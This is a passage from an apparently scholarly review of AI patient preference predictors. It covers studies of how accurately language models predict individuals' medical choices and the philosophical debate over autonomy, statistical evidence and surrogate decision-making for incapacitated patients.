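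Part of the remaining error may have been unavoidable. Statistical models of choice usually assume that people choose the option they value more only most of the time. In the standard version, the probability of choosing treatment A over B is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ)).

If treatment A is better for the patient by one unit, she chooses it about 73% of the time. Even a predictor that knew her values perfectly would be right in only about 73% of such cases. This kind of noise in synthetic patients' choices limits how accurate any predictor can be, as does inconsistency in real people's answers. GPT-4 was more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously.

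The synthetic patients in that study had similar preferences, so GPT-4 could have succeeded by learning the group's average preferences. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, used 605 synthetic patients whose preferences differed. Each patient made six choices between kidneys offered for transplant, which varied in how long the kidney would work normally, how long it would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted one of the six choices with 75.5% accuracy after seeing one of the others, 78.2% after seeing three and 80.0% after seeing all five.

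GPT-4 therefore did better on the kidney questions with one example than it did in the cancer study with 28. The number of examples can't explain that difference, so the kidney questions must have been easier. Four more examples raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, and the comparison didn't include a test with no examples, so most of the 80% accuracy could reflect preferences about kidneys that nearly everyone shares.

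Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found no such gain. They used the answers of 132 real people, each of whom had decided 40 times which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependants and how much they drank before their diagnosis. The researchers gave each language model 20 of a respondent's decisions, told it to represent that person's values, and asked it to predict the other 20. They also trained two simple classifiers from scratch on the same 20 decisions. One was a decision tree, which asks up to four yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether patient A is under 40. The other was a very small neural network. Accuracy was as follows:

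| Predictor | Without examples | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Average of all eight language models | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

When respondents could also choose to flip a coin, every predictor did worse, but the pattern was the same. The 20 examples contained enough information to predict a person's other choices, but the language models, from 2024 and 2025, did not use it.

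The disagreement is better explained by each model's tendencies before it saw any examples. The models' age doesn't explain it, since GPT-4 is older than all of them. Language models have strong default preferences on questions about who deserves a kidney. In another experiment in the same study, the researchers asked each of eight models every question 60 times. The models departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of their answers, whereas 17.3% of human answers went against the human majority. Twenty examples in a prompt may be too weak to overcome such strong preferences, while a classifier trained from scratch starts with none. In Cheng's studies, the patients chose treatments for themselves. A model that predicts people will want longer survival and a working kidney starts out roughly right, so the examples only have to adjust its predictions rather than reverse them.

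Another difference is that synthetic patients follow the formula that generated them, while a real respondent may always save the younger patient, or consider drinking only when the patients are the same age. Decision trees are well suited to rules like these.

Access to people's reasons probably matters too. The kidney models were given only choices and had to infer which of three attributes had decided each one, whereas P4-DT's patients could write what mattered to them. *PACIFIC* (2026), a study of whether models can use the personality traits behind people's preferences, supports this explanation. Models were most accurate, at 76%, when each stated preference came with a correct label for the trait behind it. Without labels, giving them 25 mixed preferences instead of five lowered accuracy slightly, from 61.5% to 59.5%. More examples are of little use if a model can't identify what they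 illustrate, and a short comment such as "I chose this because I couldn't bear to need a carer" serves much the same purpose as a label.

If this explanation is right, a designer should collect reasons with every choice and not rely on a language model to find patterns in numbers. A simple classifier finds those patterns better, but only for cases with the same attributes as the examples. A hospital case arrives as several pages of notes, which a language model can turn into attributes such as years of survival and degree of dependence. The classifier could then use these to predict the person's choice. Dickerson and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions brought models much closer to the choices of people in general. Fine-tuning may therefore succeed where examples in a prompt fail, though they studied the population rather than individuals and trained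 the models on decisions rather than emails.

### Simulations built from interviews

The most widely cited evidence that a language model can stand in for a particular person comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer spoke with each for two hours about their lives. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. The researchers put each interview transcript into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer the survey questions as that person.

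*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the widely quoted 85% result is the simulations' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers after two weeks. Readers often mistake it for the percentage of answers the simulations got right. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a simulation matches 68% of their answers, its score is 68 / 80, or 85%. The choice of scale also matters in another dataset, for which *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulations built from more than 500 survey answers per person were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of the human benchmark.

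Dividing in this way is reasonable, because no predictor should have to be more consistent than the person. But the result can't be compared with the usual figures for surrogates, which haven't been adjusted this way. Earp and colleagues make this comparison in their 2026 reply to critics when they suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. Marchegiani misreads the figure in the same way but uses it against the P4. She takes 84% as the share of correct answers and argues that a fine-tuned P4 would do worse, because the simulations had access to the whole interview. She also objects, correctly, that Park and his colleagues tested prompting, so their result is not evidence for fine-tuning.

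The improvement from the interview is more informative than the total score. According to *Identity from the Outside*, simulations given only a person's demographic details scored about 70%, so the interview added about 15 points. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, cite a later version of the study in which the gain was nine points, from 74% with demographics to 83% with the interview. The survey asked about social and political attitudes, and the simulations scored only 66% in economic games. We can't infer much from either the survey or the games about how well simulations would predict a person's choices about ventilators.

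Other tests have found hardly any gain. Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise work by Peng and colleagues, who gave models either everything in that dataset of 500 answers per person or just 14 demographic facts. Accuracy was 74.8% with the full record, 74.6% with demographics alone and 73.4% with no information about the person.

The scoring partly explains why predictions made without information about the person did so well. It gives partial credit for near misses, so a model that always picks the middle of a seven-point scale never loses more than half a mark. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that, when models predicted personality from people's writing, low average error did not prove that a model had captured the individual. Many models' predictions stayed close to what they would predict for anyone.

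Kinzinger and Hartmann's own results are more favourable. They used three openly available models to simulate 500 participants in a long-running German survey, and tested the simulations on 183 questions. Accuracy rose as the models received more of each person's answers, reaching 78.8% in the best case. A raw list of past answers also worked better than a written summary of the person. A hospital that collects patients' answers should therefore keep the original answers, even if doctors mostly read a summary.

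### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a P4 fails whatever data it has. If Alice's messages and records reveal what she would want, her family and doctors should look at that evidence themselves, and the P4 is unnecessary. If they reveal nothing relevant, the P4 still produces an answer from patterns in other people's text. This makes it a P3, and a misleading one, because everyone at the bedside believes the answer comes from Alice. The answer is more misleading if it imitates her voice, although a developer could easily have the system use neutral language.

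The argument relies on two standards that Marchegiani takes from defenders of the P4. A prediction should be accurate, and it should rest on evidence about the individual. A correct guess based on what most people want meets only the accuracy standard.

Nobody can read twenty years of messages while a patient is on a ventilator, so she proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, that uses the same collection of personal data. The software divides the data into short passages, keeps the date and source of each, and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a clinician enters a question, such as whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage, a language model rewrites it as two statements, one for and one against. The software then finds the passages whose vectors are closest to each statement's.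 The output is two lists of passages in Alice's own words, each with its date, context and a link to the original, for her family and doctors to interpret.

For the woman with the stroke, the retriever would show her remark about CPR, when she made it and to whom. A fine-tuned model might have learned from that remark without leaving any way to find it. The retriever would also show both of Alice's views on life support, so her family could see that her doubts were recent and that she had confided them to a friend. Marchegiani acknowledges that this reduces privacy. The family might learn of the doubts, or of an affair, from messages that Alice never meant them to see, and the retriever would expose her friends' messages too. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

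Earp and his co-authors, who defend the P4, argued in 2024 that a language model could infer the underlying structure of a person's preferences and apply it to situations she never discussed. A woman who gave up a well-paid job to live near her grandchildren, refused a hip operation because she dreaded the recovery, and told her sister that she hated being washed by nurses may never have mentioned ventilators, but her history still bears on whether she would want one. No single passage answers that question, so reading the evidence is not enough. If the argument succeeds, it resolves the dilemma, because a model could infer the answer from her history without relying on what other people prefer.

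The kidney study gives the reply a little support. The neural network learned only from one respondent's 20 decisions, with no information about the population, yet it correctly predicted about 82% of that person's other decisions. Its predictions were individual and went beyond what the person had said. But the new cases involved the same three attributes as the old ones, so the inference was much smaller than one from grandchildren to ventilators. Park's interviews required a larger inference, from a life story to survey answers, and improved on demographic predictions by nine to 15 points. Peng's results show that a model given hundreds of a person's answers can still make almost no use of them.

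The second half of the dilemma is therefore a real risk but not inevitable, and developers can measure it. They can ask the system about a patient, replace her data with that of a stranger of the same age, sex and background, and ask again. If the answers rarely change, the system is a P3, even if it is called a P4. If they change and accuracy falls, it was using something specific to her. Marchegiani accepts that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. She asks that any test compare it with the retriever as well as with surrogates, and she thinks it would have to be much more accurate to make up for being less transparent.

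The retriever doesn't avoid inference either. In Marchegiani's sample output for Alice, the passages suggesting she might want continued treatment include "My faith is a big part of who I am", from an email to a new colleague. Her registration as an organ donor is listed among the passages suggesting she might not. Neither is about life support. Counting the remark about faith in favour of treatment relies on a belief about what religious people usually want, which is the kind of reasoning Marchegiani objects to in the P3. Counting the donor registration against treatment has a similar problem, since many donors want every treatment while they live. The sorting is also technically difficult, because "I want to be kept alive" and "I do not want to be kept alive" concern the same topic in almost the same words, so their vectors may be close together. The retriever's great advantage is that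 a reader can see such mistakes and ignore them.

This suggests using retrieval and prediction together. Earp and his co-authors imagine a P4 that supports its answer by citing an email in which the patient, saddened by a friend's father's stroke, said he would never want to live like that. A fine-tuned model can't be trusted to do this, since it might invent the email. But a system could first retrieve the passages, with dates and recipients, and then give them to a model that explains what it infers from each. This would also address Marchegiani's worry that a lifetime of data is too long for a prompt. The family could check every quotation against the original and disagree with the inference.

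Earp and his co-authors, who defend the P4, now concede that it should identify the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, which isn't always the one she would have chosen. They give the example of a patient whose terror of needles would have made him refuse an injection that he otherwise had every reason to want. This makes such a system harder to test. Every accuracy score for P4-DT, for surrogates and for the choice experiments measures agreement with what people said they would choose, so a P4 that correctly disregarded this patient's fear would be scored as wrong.

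## Does respect for a person require following their own values?

Suppose two systems predict, with 80% confidence, that the woman with the stroke would want to stay on a ventilator for a month. One bases its prediction on surveys of people like her, and the other on her own answers to a set of dilemmas. Several ethicists think that respecting a patient takes more than giving her the treatment she would have picked, so her doctors would have a reason to prefer one system even if both were equally accurate.

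### The argument for individual values

Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have authority over their own lives, including which treatments they accept.
2. This authority outlasts capacity.
3. People exercise it by acting on reasons that they accept as their own.
4. So whoever decides for a person without capacity must answer to that person's reasons, and a decision that merely matches her likely choice is not enough.

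If this is right, following a population default fails to respect a patient even when she gets what she wanted, because the reasons for the choice have nothing to do with her.

Defenders of defaults can deny that a person keeps her authority after she loses capacity. They can also accept that she keeps it but deny that respecting it requires attention to her reasons. Or they can accept the argument for decisions that affect only the patient, and point out that many decisions also affect other people.

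### The blue bus

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the P3 with an old problem in law. A blue bus hits a driver's car, and the only question for the court is who owned the bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the city's blue buses and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says that it was a Red Bus Company bus. In a civil case the driver only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If the witness is right 80% of the time, the probability that the Blue Bus Company owned the bus is still

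(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 96%.

Yet most American courts would not find the company liable on this evidence, and most legal scholars think that raising its share to 999 buses in 1,000 would make no difference. They want evidence about this particular bus, such as a second witness who identifies it as the company's.

In the medical version, a patient has written a detailed directive refusing palliative care in exactly the circumstances she is now in. The hospital's ethics board finds that 99.94% of people with her demographic characteristics prefer palliative care. It concludes that she must have been wrong about her wishes, and the doctors give her the care she refused. Nobody has proposed using a predictor this way, and most people would say that the hospital has wronged her, but Sharadin shows that it is hard to say how. She can't complain that she is less likely to get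 what she wants, because people sometimes misjudge their own preferences, and he can raise the percentage in the example until the statistics are more reliable than her directive. She could complain that the doctors ignored the directive itself, but he thinks it odd to insist on a treatment only because you once asked for it.

Part of the board's mistake was statistical. The 99.94% figure covers everyone with her characteristics, and hardly any of them have refused palliative care in writing. Out of a million such people, 600 don't want it. Suppose that 60 of those 600 say so in a directive, and that ten of the other 999,400 do so by mistake. Then 60 of the 70 people with such a directive, or 86%, really don't want palliative care, and the board should have followed hers. This doesn't remove the puzzle, because Sharadin could raise his percentage again. In practice, though, an unusual written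 refusal will often be better evidence than the statistics that contradict it.

Funer and Hempeler give a more complete answer. They follow Buchanan and Brock, who argued in a standard book on surrogate decisions that a directive is more than evidence of what someone would choose, because writing it is itself an act of choice. A conscious patient who refuses an operation is making a decision, not giving the surgeon data to weigh against a survey. If a directive has the same force, the patient in Sharadin's case has a complaint that Sharadin left out, that the board reversed a decision she had made. This would also explain why no percentage seems high enough.

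The same argument counts against the P4. Ten years of emails may contain much evidence about what a woman prefers, but no decision about ventilators. The argument therefore favours explicit statements over every kind of prediction, including predictions from personal data. It also makes it important to know whether a person meant a statement as an instruction. When the woman with the stroke said five years ago that she would want CPR, she may have only been thinking aloud. A system that records people's wishes should ask them which they mean.

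Sharadin offers two explanations of the unease about statistics. One is that predicting a patient's wishes from her group treats them as if her age or education had caused them, when she formed them for reasons and could have revised them. On this view the unease is justified, because predicting her wishes this way insults her autonomy.

The other explanation is that the unease comes from a misunderstanding. A dinner guest knows that his host listens to National Public Radio (NPR), has read that its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale, and brings wine. He isn't assuming that the radio made her like wine. Even if something in her background did, nearly all preferences have such causes, so this wouldn't make the preference any less her own. If he tells her "I know you listen to NPR", she may feel he has reduced her to a type. But once he explains that he only wanted to bring something she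 would enjoy, she has no reason to stay offended. Sharadin finds this explanation more plausible, but he formally concludes only that anyone who objects to bare statistics in court should also object to them at the bedside.

### Whether the evidence has to be her kind of reason

In a comment on Sharadin's paper, John agreed that predicting someone's preference doesn't imply that her demographic traits caused it, but he worries about which facts the prediction uses. He imagines Jane, who grew up in a churchgoing family and, after reflection, decided that its religion is true. If an algorithm predicts her wishes from her religious upbringing, it uses something she regards as relevant, and she might even consult it herself to work out what she thinks. If it gets the same answer from her age, which plays no part in how she sees herself, John thinks it doesn't fully respect her autonomy. This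 would explain why many people would rather leave the decision to a husband or sister who is wrong more often, since a relative at least tries to think in the patient's own terms. John compares it to preferring a birthday present chosen by his son to one picked by Amazon's software, even if the software is more likely to choose well. He doesn't rule out using such predictors in hospitals, because giving patients the treatment they want is also part of respecting them.

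Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied to both Sharadin and John in 2022. They answer the complaint about statistics by arguing that the courtroom differs from most of these medical decisions. The law presumes that the bus company is not liable, and the driver must overcome that presumption. When a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease has pneumonia and needs a ventilator, there is often no presumed choice, so doctors have no reason to exclude any kind of evidence. They acknowledge that CPR is an exception, because giving it is already the clinical norm. Figures on similar people would therefore be a poor reason to withhold CPR from the woman with the stroke, but a better one for deciding how long to keep her on a ventilator.

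Jardas and co-authors reply to John that a predictor treats a patient's age as a sign of what she wants, not as a reason for or against treatment. They describe Tilquin, who is unconscious after a car accident, and her surrogate Suarez, who doesn't know whether she would want aggressive treatment. Entering her place of birth would raise the prediction's chance of matching her wishes from 55% to 75%, but Tilquin was not proud of where she came from and didn't want it to influence decisions about her. Jardas and co-authors accept that Suarez has a dilemma, but they deny that Tilquin's autonomy gives him reasons on both sides. They understand autonomy as concerning how a person's life goes, which includes whether Tilquin is given a breathing tube but not how Suarez reasons. On their view, entering her birthplace therefore serves her autonomy, though it goes against her separate wish about how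 he should decide.

They support this with a game show in which a contestant wins a million dollars if her spouse correctly guesses all her treatment preferences. Almost any contestant would want the spouse to use whatever method works best, even one that relies on facts she would never count as reasons. The example proves less than they suggest, because only correct answers matter on a game show, and whether the same is true of medical decisions is the point in dispute. A doctor who operates on a competent patient without asking has wronged her even if she would have said yes.

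Jardas and co-authors could reply that this doctor bypassed a choice the patient was able to make, while an unconscious patient has no choice to bypass. That is a good reply for most patients, who never said how others should predict their wishes. For them, accuracy is probably most of what matters, and John's worry seems too weak to justify giving up 20 percentage points of it. But Tilquin told her surrogate to ignore her birthplace, which is as much an act of choice as writing a directive, and she may have been willing to accept the higher risk of a wrong treatment.

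### Whether personal data meets the demand

Earp and colleagues noted in 2024 that some critics of the P3 would accept a prediction only if it used information that the patient herself would consider relevant. They added that the P4 better meets this condition because it uses information about her.

But information about a person isn't always one of her reasons. Marchegiani describes a model that has learned a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support after severe brain damage. If a patient often does the first two, the model may predict that she would refuse, and it may be right. Although all the evidence is personal, Jane would find this even stranger than a prediction from her age. A classifier that learns from someone's earlier choices without access to why she made them has the same problem. Jardas and co-authors mention that lawyers also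 object to inferring what someone did from how often that person did it before, so using individual data doesn't necessarily avoid the problem of bare statistics. A system meets John's standard only if it uses what the patient cared about, and its developers have to design it to do so.

Starke and Jox (2024) argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that predicting a person's preferences accurately isn't enough to respect her autonomy, since a prediction can be accurate by chance. Respecting her autonomy also requires understanding and applying the reasoning behind her preferences, which requires knowing her and her history. They add that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy, because respect is a form of recognition between persons. On this view, a language model can't do it at all. They also point out that a relative whose answer about life support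 changed with the doctor's wording would soon be replaced as surrogate, and that language models have sometimes changed their answers in this way.

Keeping a human in charge would not satisfy Starke and Jox either. Once a predictor has proved more accurate than surrogates, they doubt that any surrogate would dare, or be allowed, to overrule it. There is little evidence on this. In the small P4-DT study, surrogates often rejected correct predictions, but nobody had yet shown them that the system was more accurate than they were. Starke and Jox also fear that families and doctors will welcome the predictor because it spares them a painful responsibility, in decisions that nobody can check afterwards. They still wanted researchers to test whether prediction works, and both later helped build the Swiss predictor.

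In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues say that whether language models can understand depends on what "understanding" means. If it means handling reasons competently, the models may be capable of it. If it means consciously grasping how things fit together, they probably aren't. Either way, Earp and colleagues doubt that a predictor needs understanding. A family may not know why a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, but it still helps them to know that he would. They add that human surrogates must rarely have the deep understanding that Starke and Jox describe, because otherwise they would predict better.

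The example of Grandpa works as long as his situation is the one he had in mind. If doctors put his chance of full recovery at 30%, or expect him to recover his memory but not his speech, the family needs to know the reasons for the 25%. Understanding his reasons therefore helps the family get the answer right, even if respect doesn't strictly require it. As for recognition between persons, his daughter can respect him by using the software's output, much as she would by reading his letters, and nobody has to think that the software itself respects him. This defence fails if she simply does whatever the software recommends, which is what Starke and Jox expect.

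### Annoni's challenge

In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) goes further than any of these critics. He denies both that a surrogate using a P4 can meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who can no longer decide and that respecting autonomy amounts to satisfying treatment preferences. But in a summary of the paper, *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), he says that a P4 could still be worth building because it would honour the patient's unique identity and ease the burden on surrogates.

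His opponents Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reconstruct his main argument as follows. If doctors can respect a patient's autonomy simply by acting in line with her values, without any choice on her part, they should be able to do the same for competent patients. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, reasonably assuming the patient would prefer it, and claim to have respected the patient's autonomy. Since that is absurd, respecting autonomy can't mean acting in line with someone's values.

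Earp and colleagues reply that respect takes different forms in different circumstances. When a patient is competent, his choice comes first, and a doctor who deceives him undermines that choice however well the placebo fits his values. When a patient lacks capacity, doctors should look first to her directive and then to the values she held when she was last competent. Earp and colleagues agree that she has no autonomy now, but they want surrogates to respect the autonomy she used to have. They also think that Annoni's standard, on which respect requires the patient's own explicit and specific consent, would rule out practices that almost everyone accepts, such as directives, broad consent to the storage of tissue for research, repeat prescriptions and the emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

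The reply defeats the placebo argument, since bypassing someone who could answer is worse than guessing about someone who can't. The list of accepted practices gives the P4 less support. A person who writes a directive, donates tissue or takes a long-term medicine has agreed to something in advance, if only in general terms. An unconscious patient in an emergency hasn't, but doctors can justify treating her by her best interests, without appealing to her autonomy. None of these examples resembles building a model from a patient's emails after she has lost capacity, without her ever having agreed to it.

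If a competent woman authorises a P4 by saying that she wants doctors to follow its prediction, doctors who follow it are carrying out her decision. She could also authorise a P3, and would then be using her authority to choose a population default. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal by two other ethicists to let a P4 draft a directive, which the person then corrects and approves while she still has capacity. Her approval would make the prediction her own choice, and this would meet most of the objections that Annoni, Funer and Hempeler raise.

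Getting people to explain themselves to software may also be easier than it sounds. In *AI-powered psychotherapy as a model for improving disclosure and substitute judgment*, McFarland cites patients' greater willingness to disclose personal information to AI systems as a reason not to dismiss such tools as incompatible with autonomy. Alice, who hid her religious doubts from her family, might have typed them into a questionnaire.

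Even if Annoni is right about autonomy, that does little to support population defaults. A default does nothing to honour a patient's unique identity, so his view still favours evidence about the individual. But his view may give that evidence less weight against other concerns. If a decision belongs to the patient, her family's distress isn't a good enough reason to overrule her, whereas surrogates who are only honouring her identity might weigh that against reducing their own burden, which Annoni treats as a separate goal.

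### Deciding for oneself and having one's values honoured

Much of this dispute comes from using "autonomy" to mean two different things. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) distinguish autonomy as sovereignty (making one's own decisions) from autonomy as authenticity (having decisions that are consistent with one's preferences).

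Annoni objects on grounds of sovereignty that a P4 can't help an unconscious woman understand her options, weigh them and decide. But neither can her husband, as Benzinger and colleagues observe, so the objection gives no reason to prefer human surrogates to a P4. If she wrote a directive, however, she exercised her sovereignty in writing it, so overriding it because of a statistic is more serious than using the same statistic when there is no directive.

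Worries about accuracy concern authenticity, and so does Marchegiani's complaint that a P4 may fall back on what other people would want. These worries are most pressing for patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or sex, and for those whose culture appears rarely in the training data. John's worry also concerns authenticity, but it covers how the decision relates to the patient's view of herself as well as whether it matches her preference. Starke and Jox ask that the people deciding engage with the patient as a person, which fits neither meaning well. A hospital could meet this request by making sure that someone who knows her takes part, whatever software it uses.

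Another objection applies before a person loses capacity. Daus (2025) argues in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy* that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people work out which of their preferences matter most, and that thinking about death helps them do this. People who expect a P4 to predict their preferences may never work this out themselves. This is speculative, and many people already avoid thinking about death. But it is a reason to prefer dilemmas and interviews, which make a person think, to a model that infers her preferences from her messages. It is an even stronger reason to avoid a population default, which doesn't involve her at all.

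### The choice she would make and the choice that fits

Schwan, another critic whom Earp and colleagues answer in their 2026 paper, asked whether a P4 should predict the choice the patient would actually make or find the one most consistent with her values and commitments. These are usually the same, but they differ for a patient whose only reason to refuse an injection is his terror of needles. A proxy would withhold the drug if it predicted his choice, but give it if it looked for the best fit with his values.

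Earp and his co-authors prefer fit, because they don't think irrational fears, weakness of will or passing moods should settle what happens to someone. For this patient that must be right. But his case is easier than it looks, because he is unconscious and won't see the needle. If someone had asked him beforehand whether he would want the injection if he were unconscious, he might well have said yes. If so, the actual-choice standard also supports the injection, as long as it is applied to the situation he is really in.

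Alice's case is harder. With her family around the bed, she would probably ask to stay on life support because she fears their judgment. Given her private doubts, stopping might fit her own beliefs better. But loyalty to her family may also be one of her deepest commitments, in which case what looks like fear is partly an expression of her values. Someone has to decide which it is, and a surrogate who thinks continued treatment is pointless will tend to see fear, while one who shares the family's faith will tend to see conviction. A proxy that is free to decide which of a person's motives are really hers can easily end up following somebody else's view of what is good for her.

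The two meanings of autonomy help explain why the needle case supports opposite conclusions. A competent adult may refuse an injection out of fear, and a doctor who held him down and gave it anyway, citing his deeper values, would violate his sovereignty. Giving it when he is unconscious serves authenticity and overrides no decision of his, unless he has already refused in writing. Earp and his co-authors put specific directives ahead of inferred values, so a written refusal should stand even if fear prompted it. Inferred values would then guide treatment only where the patient left no decision.

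Within those limits, a sensible safeguard would be to set aside a patient's fear only when his record shows that he saw it as an obstacle. He might have had therapy for it, or told his wife he wished he could just get injections over with. Better still, an interviewer could ask him what doctors should do if he needs a treatment he would be too frightened to accept.

### Where a default has the better claim

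The argument for following individual values assumes that the person has left some evidence of them. Some patients arrive unconscious, with no papers, friends or relatives. Nobody knows these patients' own reasons, so their doctors can't be disregarding them, and refusing to use general knowledge about what people want would not make the decision more personal. Jardas and co-authors think a purely statistical prediction is most valuable and least objectionable in such cases. The default still involves someone's judgment. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, discusses such a patient and points out that designers must choose which facts a predictor may use and how much weight to give each, and that several answers may be equally reasonable.

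Best interests can also outweigh weak evidence about a person's wishes. Jardas and co-authors describe a 30-year-old who is unconscious after a car accident and who, with a short course of treatment, can expect another 50 years of good life. Nobody would let the family refuse treatment on the basis of their own preferences, and doctors would want compelling evidence that the patient would have refused it. A remark at a party about not wanting to live on machines wouldn't be enough, though it might be for a very old patient with a slim chance of recovery. The more a person stands to lose if the proxy has misread her wishes, the clearer the evidence of them should be before the proxy follows them instead of the default.

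Some people's own values favour leaving the decision to others. Most of the older patients in the survey described earlier wanted this. Jardas and co-authors cite other surveys in which up to one in four patients wanted their doctors, rather than their family, to decide. Some ethicists go further and argue that families have a right to decide regardless of what the patient wanted, because illness affects the whole family and a patient's good isn't separate from that of the people she loves. The case of the 30-year-old shows why few would accept this without limits. But a woman who says "let my daughter decide" has expressed a value, and a proxy doesn't follow that value if it overrules the daughter, even if it predicts the woman's treatment preferences better than the daughter does.

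How many people feel this way depends on what they assume about their families. In the largest survey that Jardas and co-authors found, respondents considered a predictor that made surrogates more accurate:

| How respondents would want the prediction used | Share |
|---|---|
| The family receives it and decides | 54% |
| Doctors follow it unless the family objects | 18% |
| Doctors follow it even if the family objects | 7% |
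| Not at all | 15% |

Most people therefore want both their family and the prediction. Many who want their family involved say this is because the family knows their wishes, and only 21.8% put the family's involvement first even when the family doesn't know them. Since surrogates are wrong about those wishes roughly a third of the time, many people may be trusting their families for a mistaken reason. An interviewer could tell them how accurate surrogates are and ask again.

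The 15% who don't want a predictor at all are a problem for anyone who would use one on everybody. Mainz (2022) argues in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* that such preferences about how others work out what a patient wants give a reason against using the predictor, though other reasons may outweigh it. Jardas and co-authors accept that a patient's opposition is a reason not to use it on her. A hospital still needs a default for patients who never said who should decide or how. The survey suggests giving the family the prediction and letting them decide, while allowing people to choose otherwise in advance.

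The remaining argument for defaults concerns decisions that affect other people. Even perfect knowledge of someone's values wouldn't settle these decisions, because caring about something doesn't give a person authority over it. Jardas and co-authors borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to care a great deal about whether she succeeds in life. If a friend of Parfit's later helps her, that may be kind, but it doesn't respect Parfit's autonomy, because her success isn't part of how his own life goes.

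No respondent in the kidney study has the authority to decide which stranger lives. So although a small neural network could predict a respondent's choices quite well, its predictions are no basis for allocating a real kidney. A publicly agreed rule is the right kind of answer, even when personal preferences can be predicted. The same goes for spending a limited health budget, where the care one patient wants can leave less for others and public support for the rules makes hard decisions easier to accept. The rule need not copy the majority's opinions, which may include a dislike of people who drink.

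This limits requests for treatment much more than refusals. A patient who refuses a ventilator usually takes nothing from others, but one who wants a ventilator for three months may occupy the last intensive care bed. Effects on relatives are less clear-cut. A woman's wish not to burden her daughter is one of her own values, and a proxy should give it the weight she did. The daughter's interests also matter in their own right, and she can speak for herself.

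A hospital that applies such a rule should say so. If it has one ventilator and two patients who need it, the woman's earlier statements can show that she would accept it, but not that she should get it before the other patient. If she doesn't get it, the hospital should tell her family that it had only one, not that she would probably have refused it.

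## How elicited preferences can misrepresent a person

The case for following a person's own values assumes that the record shows what those values are. The woman with the stroke may have said she wanted CPR because her son was in the room, or because she thought most people survive it. If so, a proxy that did exactly what she said would fail to follow her values.

Misrepresentation is a systematic gap between what a person values and what the record or the AI says they value. It differs from random inconsistency, where someone answers the same question differently on different days. Suppose that a recorded answer is

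*r* = *v* + *b* + *e*,

where *v* is what the person values, *b* is a bias that pushes every answer the same way, and *e* is random variation with standard deviation *σ*. If an interviewer asks *n* times and averages the answers, the random part shrinks to about *σ*/√*n*. Asking 16 times cuts it to a quarter but leaves *b* untouched, so someone can be perfectly consistent and still misrepresented.

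Accuracy scores don't reveal *b* either, because they measure agreement with the person's own answers. A system that has learned to repeat a biased answer therefore looks accurate.

### Good impressions and wrong facts

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Earp and colleagues accept that it affects ordinary advance care planning. People may stress their family or their religion, for instance, and play down a wish for personal freedom that conflicts with them. Alice did this when she repeated her church's view of life support to her relatives. A patient who likes her oncologist may agree to another round of chemotherapy because she thinks refusing would look like giving up.

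The direction of this bias depends on who is listening, so an interviewer can detect it by asking the person alone and again with her family present. If the answers differ, the private one may not be the true one, since she may care more about her family's approval than she admits to a stranger. But the interviewer can point out the difference and ask her which answer doctors should follow.

A person can also be sincere but wrong about the treatment. Few older people in the Swiss survey knew how rarely CPR works. Someone who asks for CPR because she believes that half of patients recover is hoping to return to her old life. If a nurse writes down only "wants CPR", the record shows a request for a procedure that will probably not achieve this and leaves out what she hoped for.

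Correcting such mistakes may upset patients less than doctors fear. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, a review of trials, includes one in which physicians used a script to tell hospital patients about life-sustaining treatment. Of the 136 patients they approached, 133 were willing to discuss CPR, 112 found the information useful and six found it disturbing.

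Asking people to think harder seems to change their answers less. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomised trial in which seriously ill hospital patients considered four scenarios. Patients encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as those who had to answer intuitively. Perhaps the intuitive answers already reflected the patients' values. But patients who don't know a survival rate also can't learn it by thinking harder.

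### Wishes shaped by constraint

Some people fully understand a treatment and refuse it because of their circumstances. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) note in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* that most patients place a high priority on not burdening the people they love. Often this is simply one of their values. But suppose a woman refuses an operation because she would need daily care afterwards, she can't afford a nurse, and her daughter would have to give up her job. Her refusal, even if accurately recorded, would be a poor guide to what she values.

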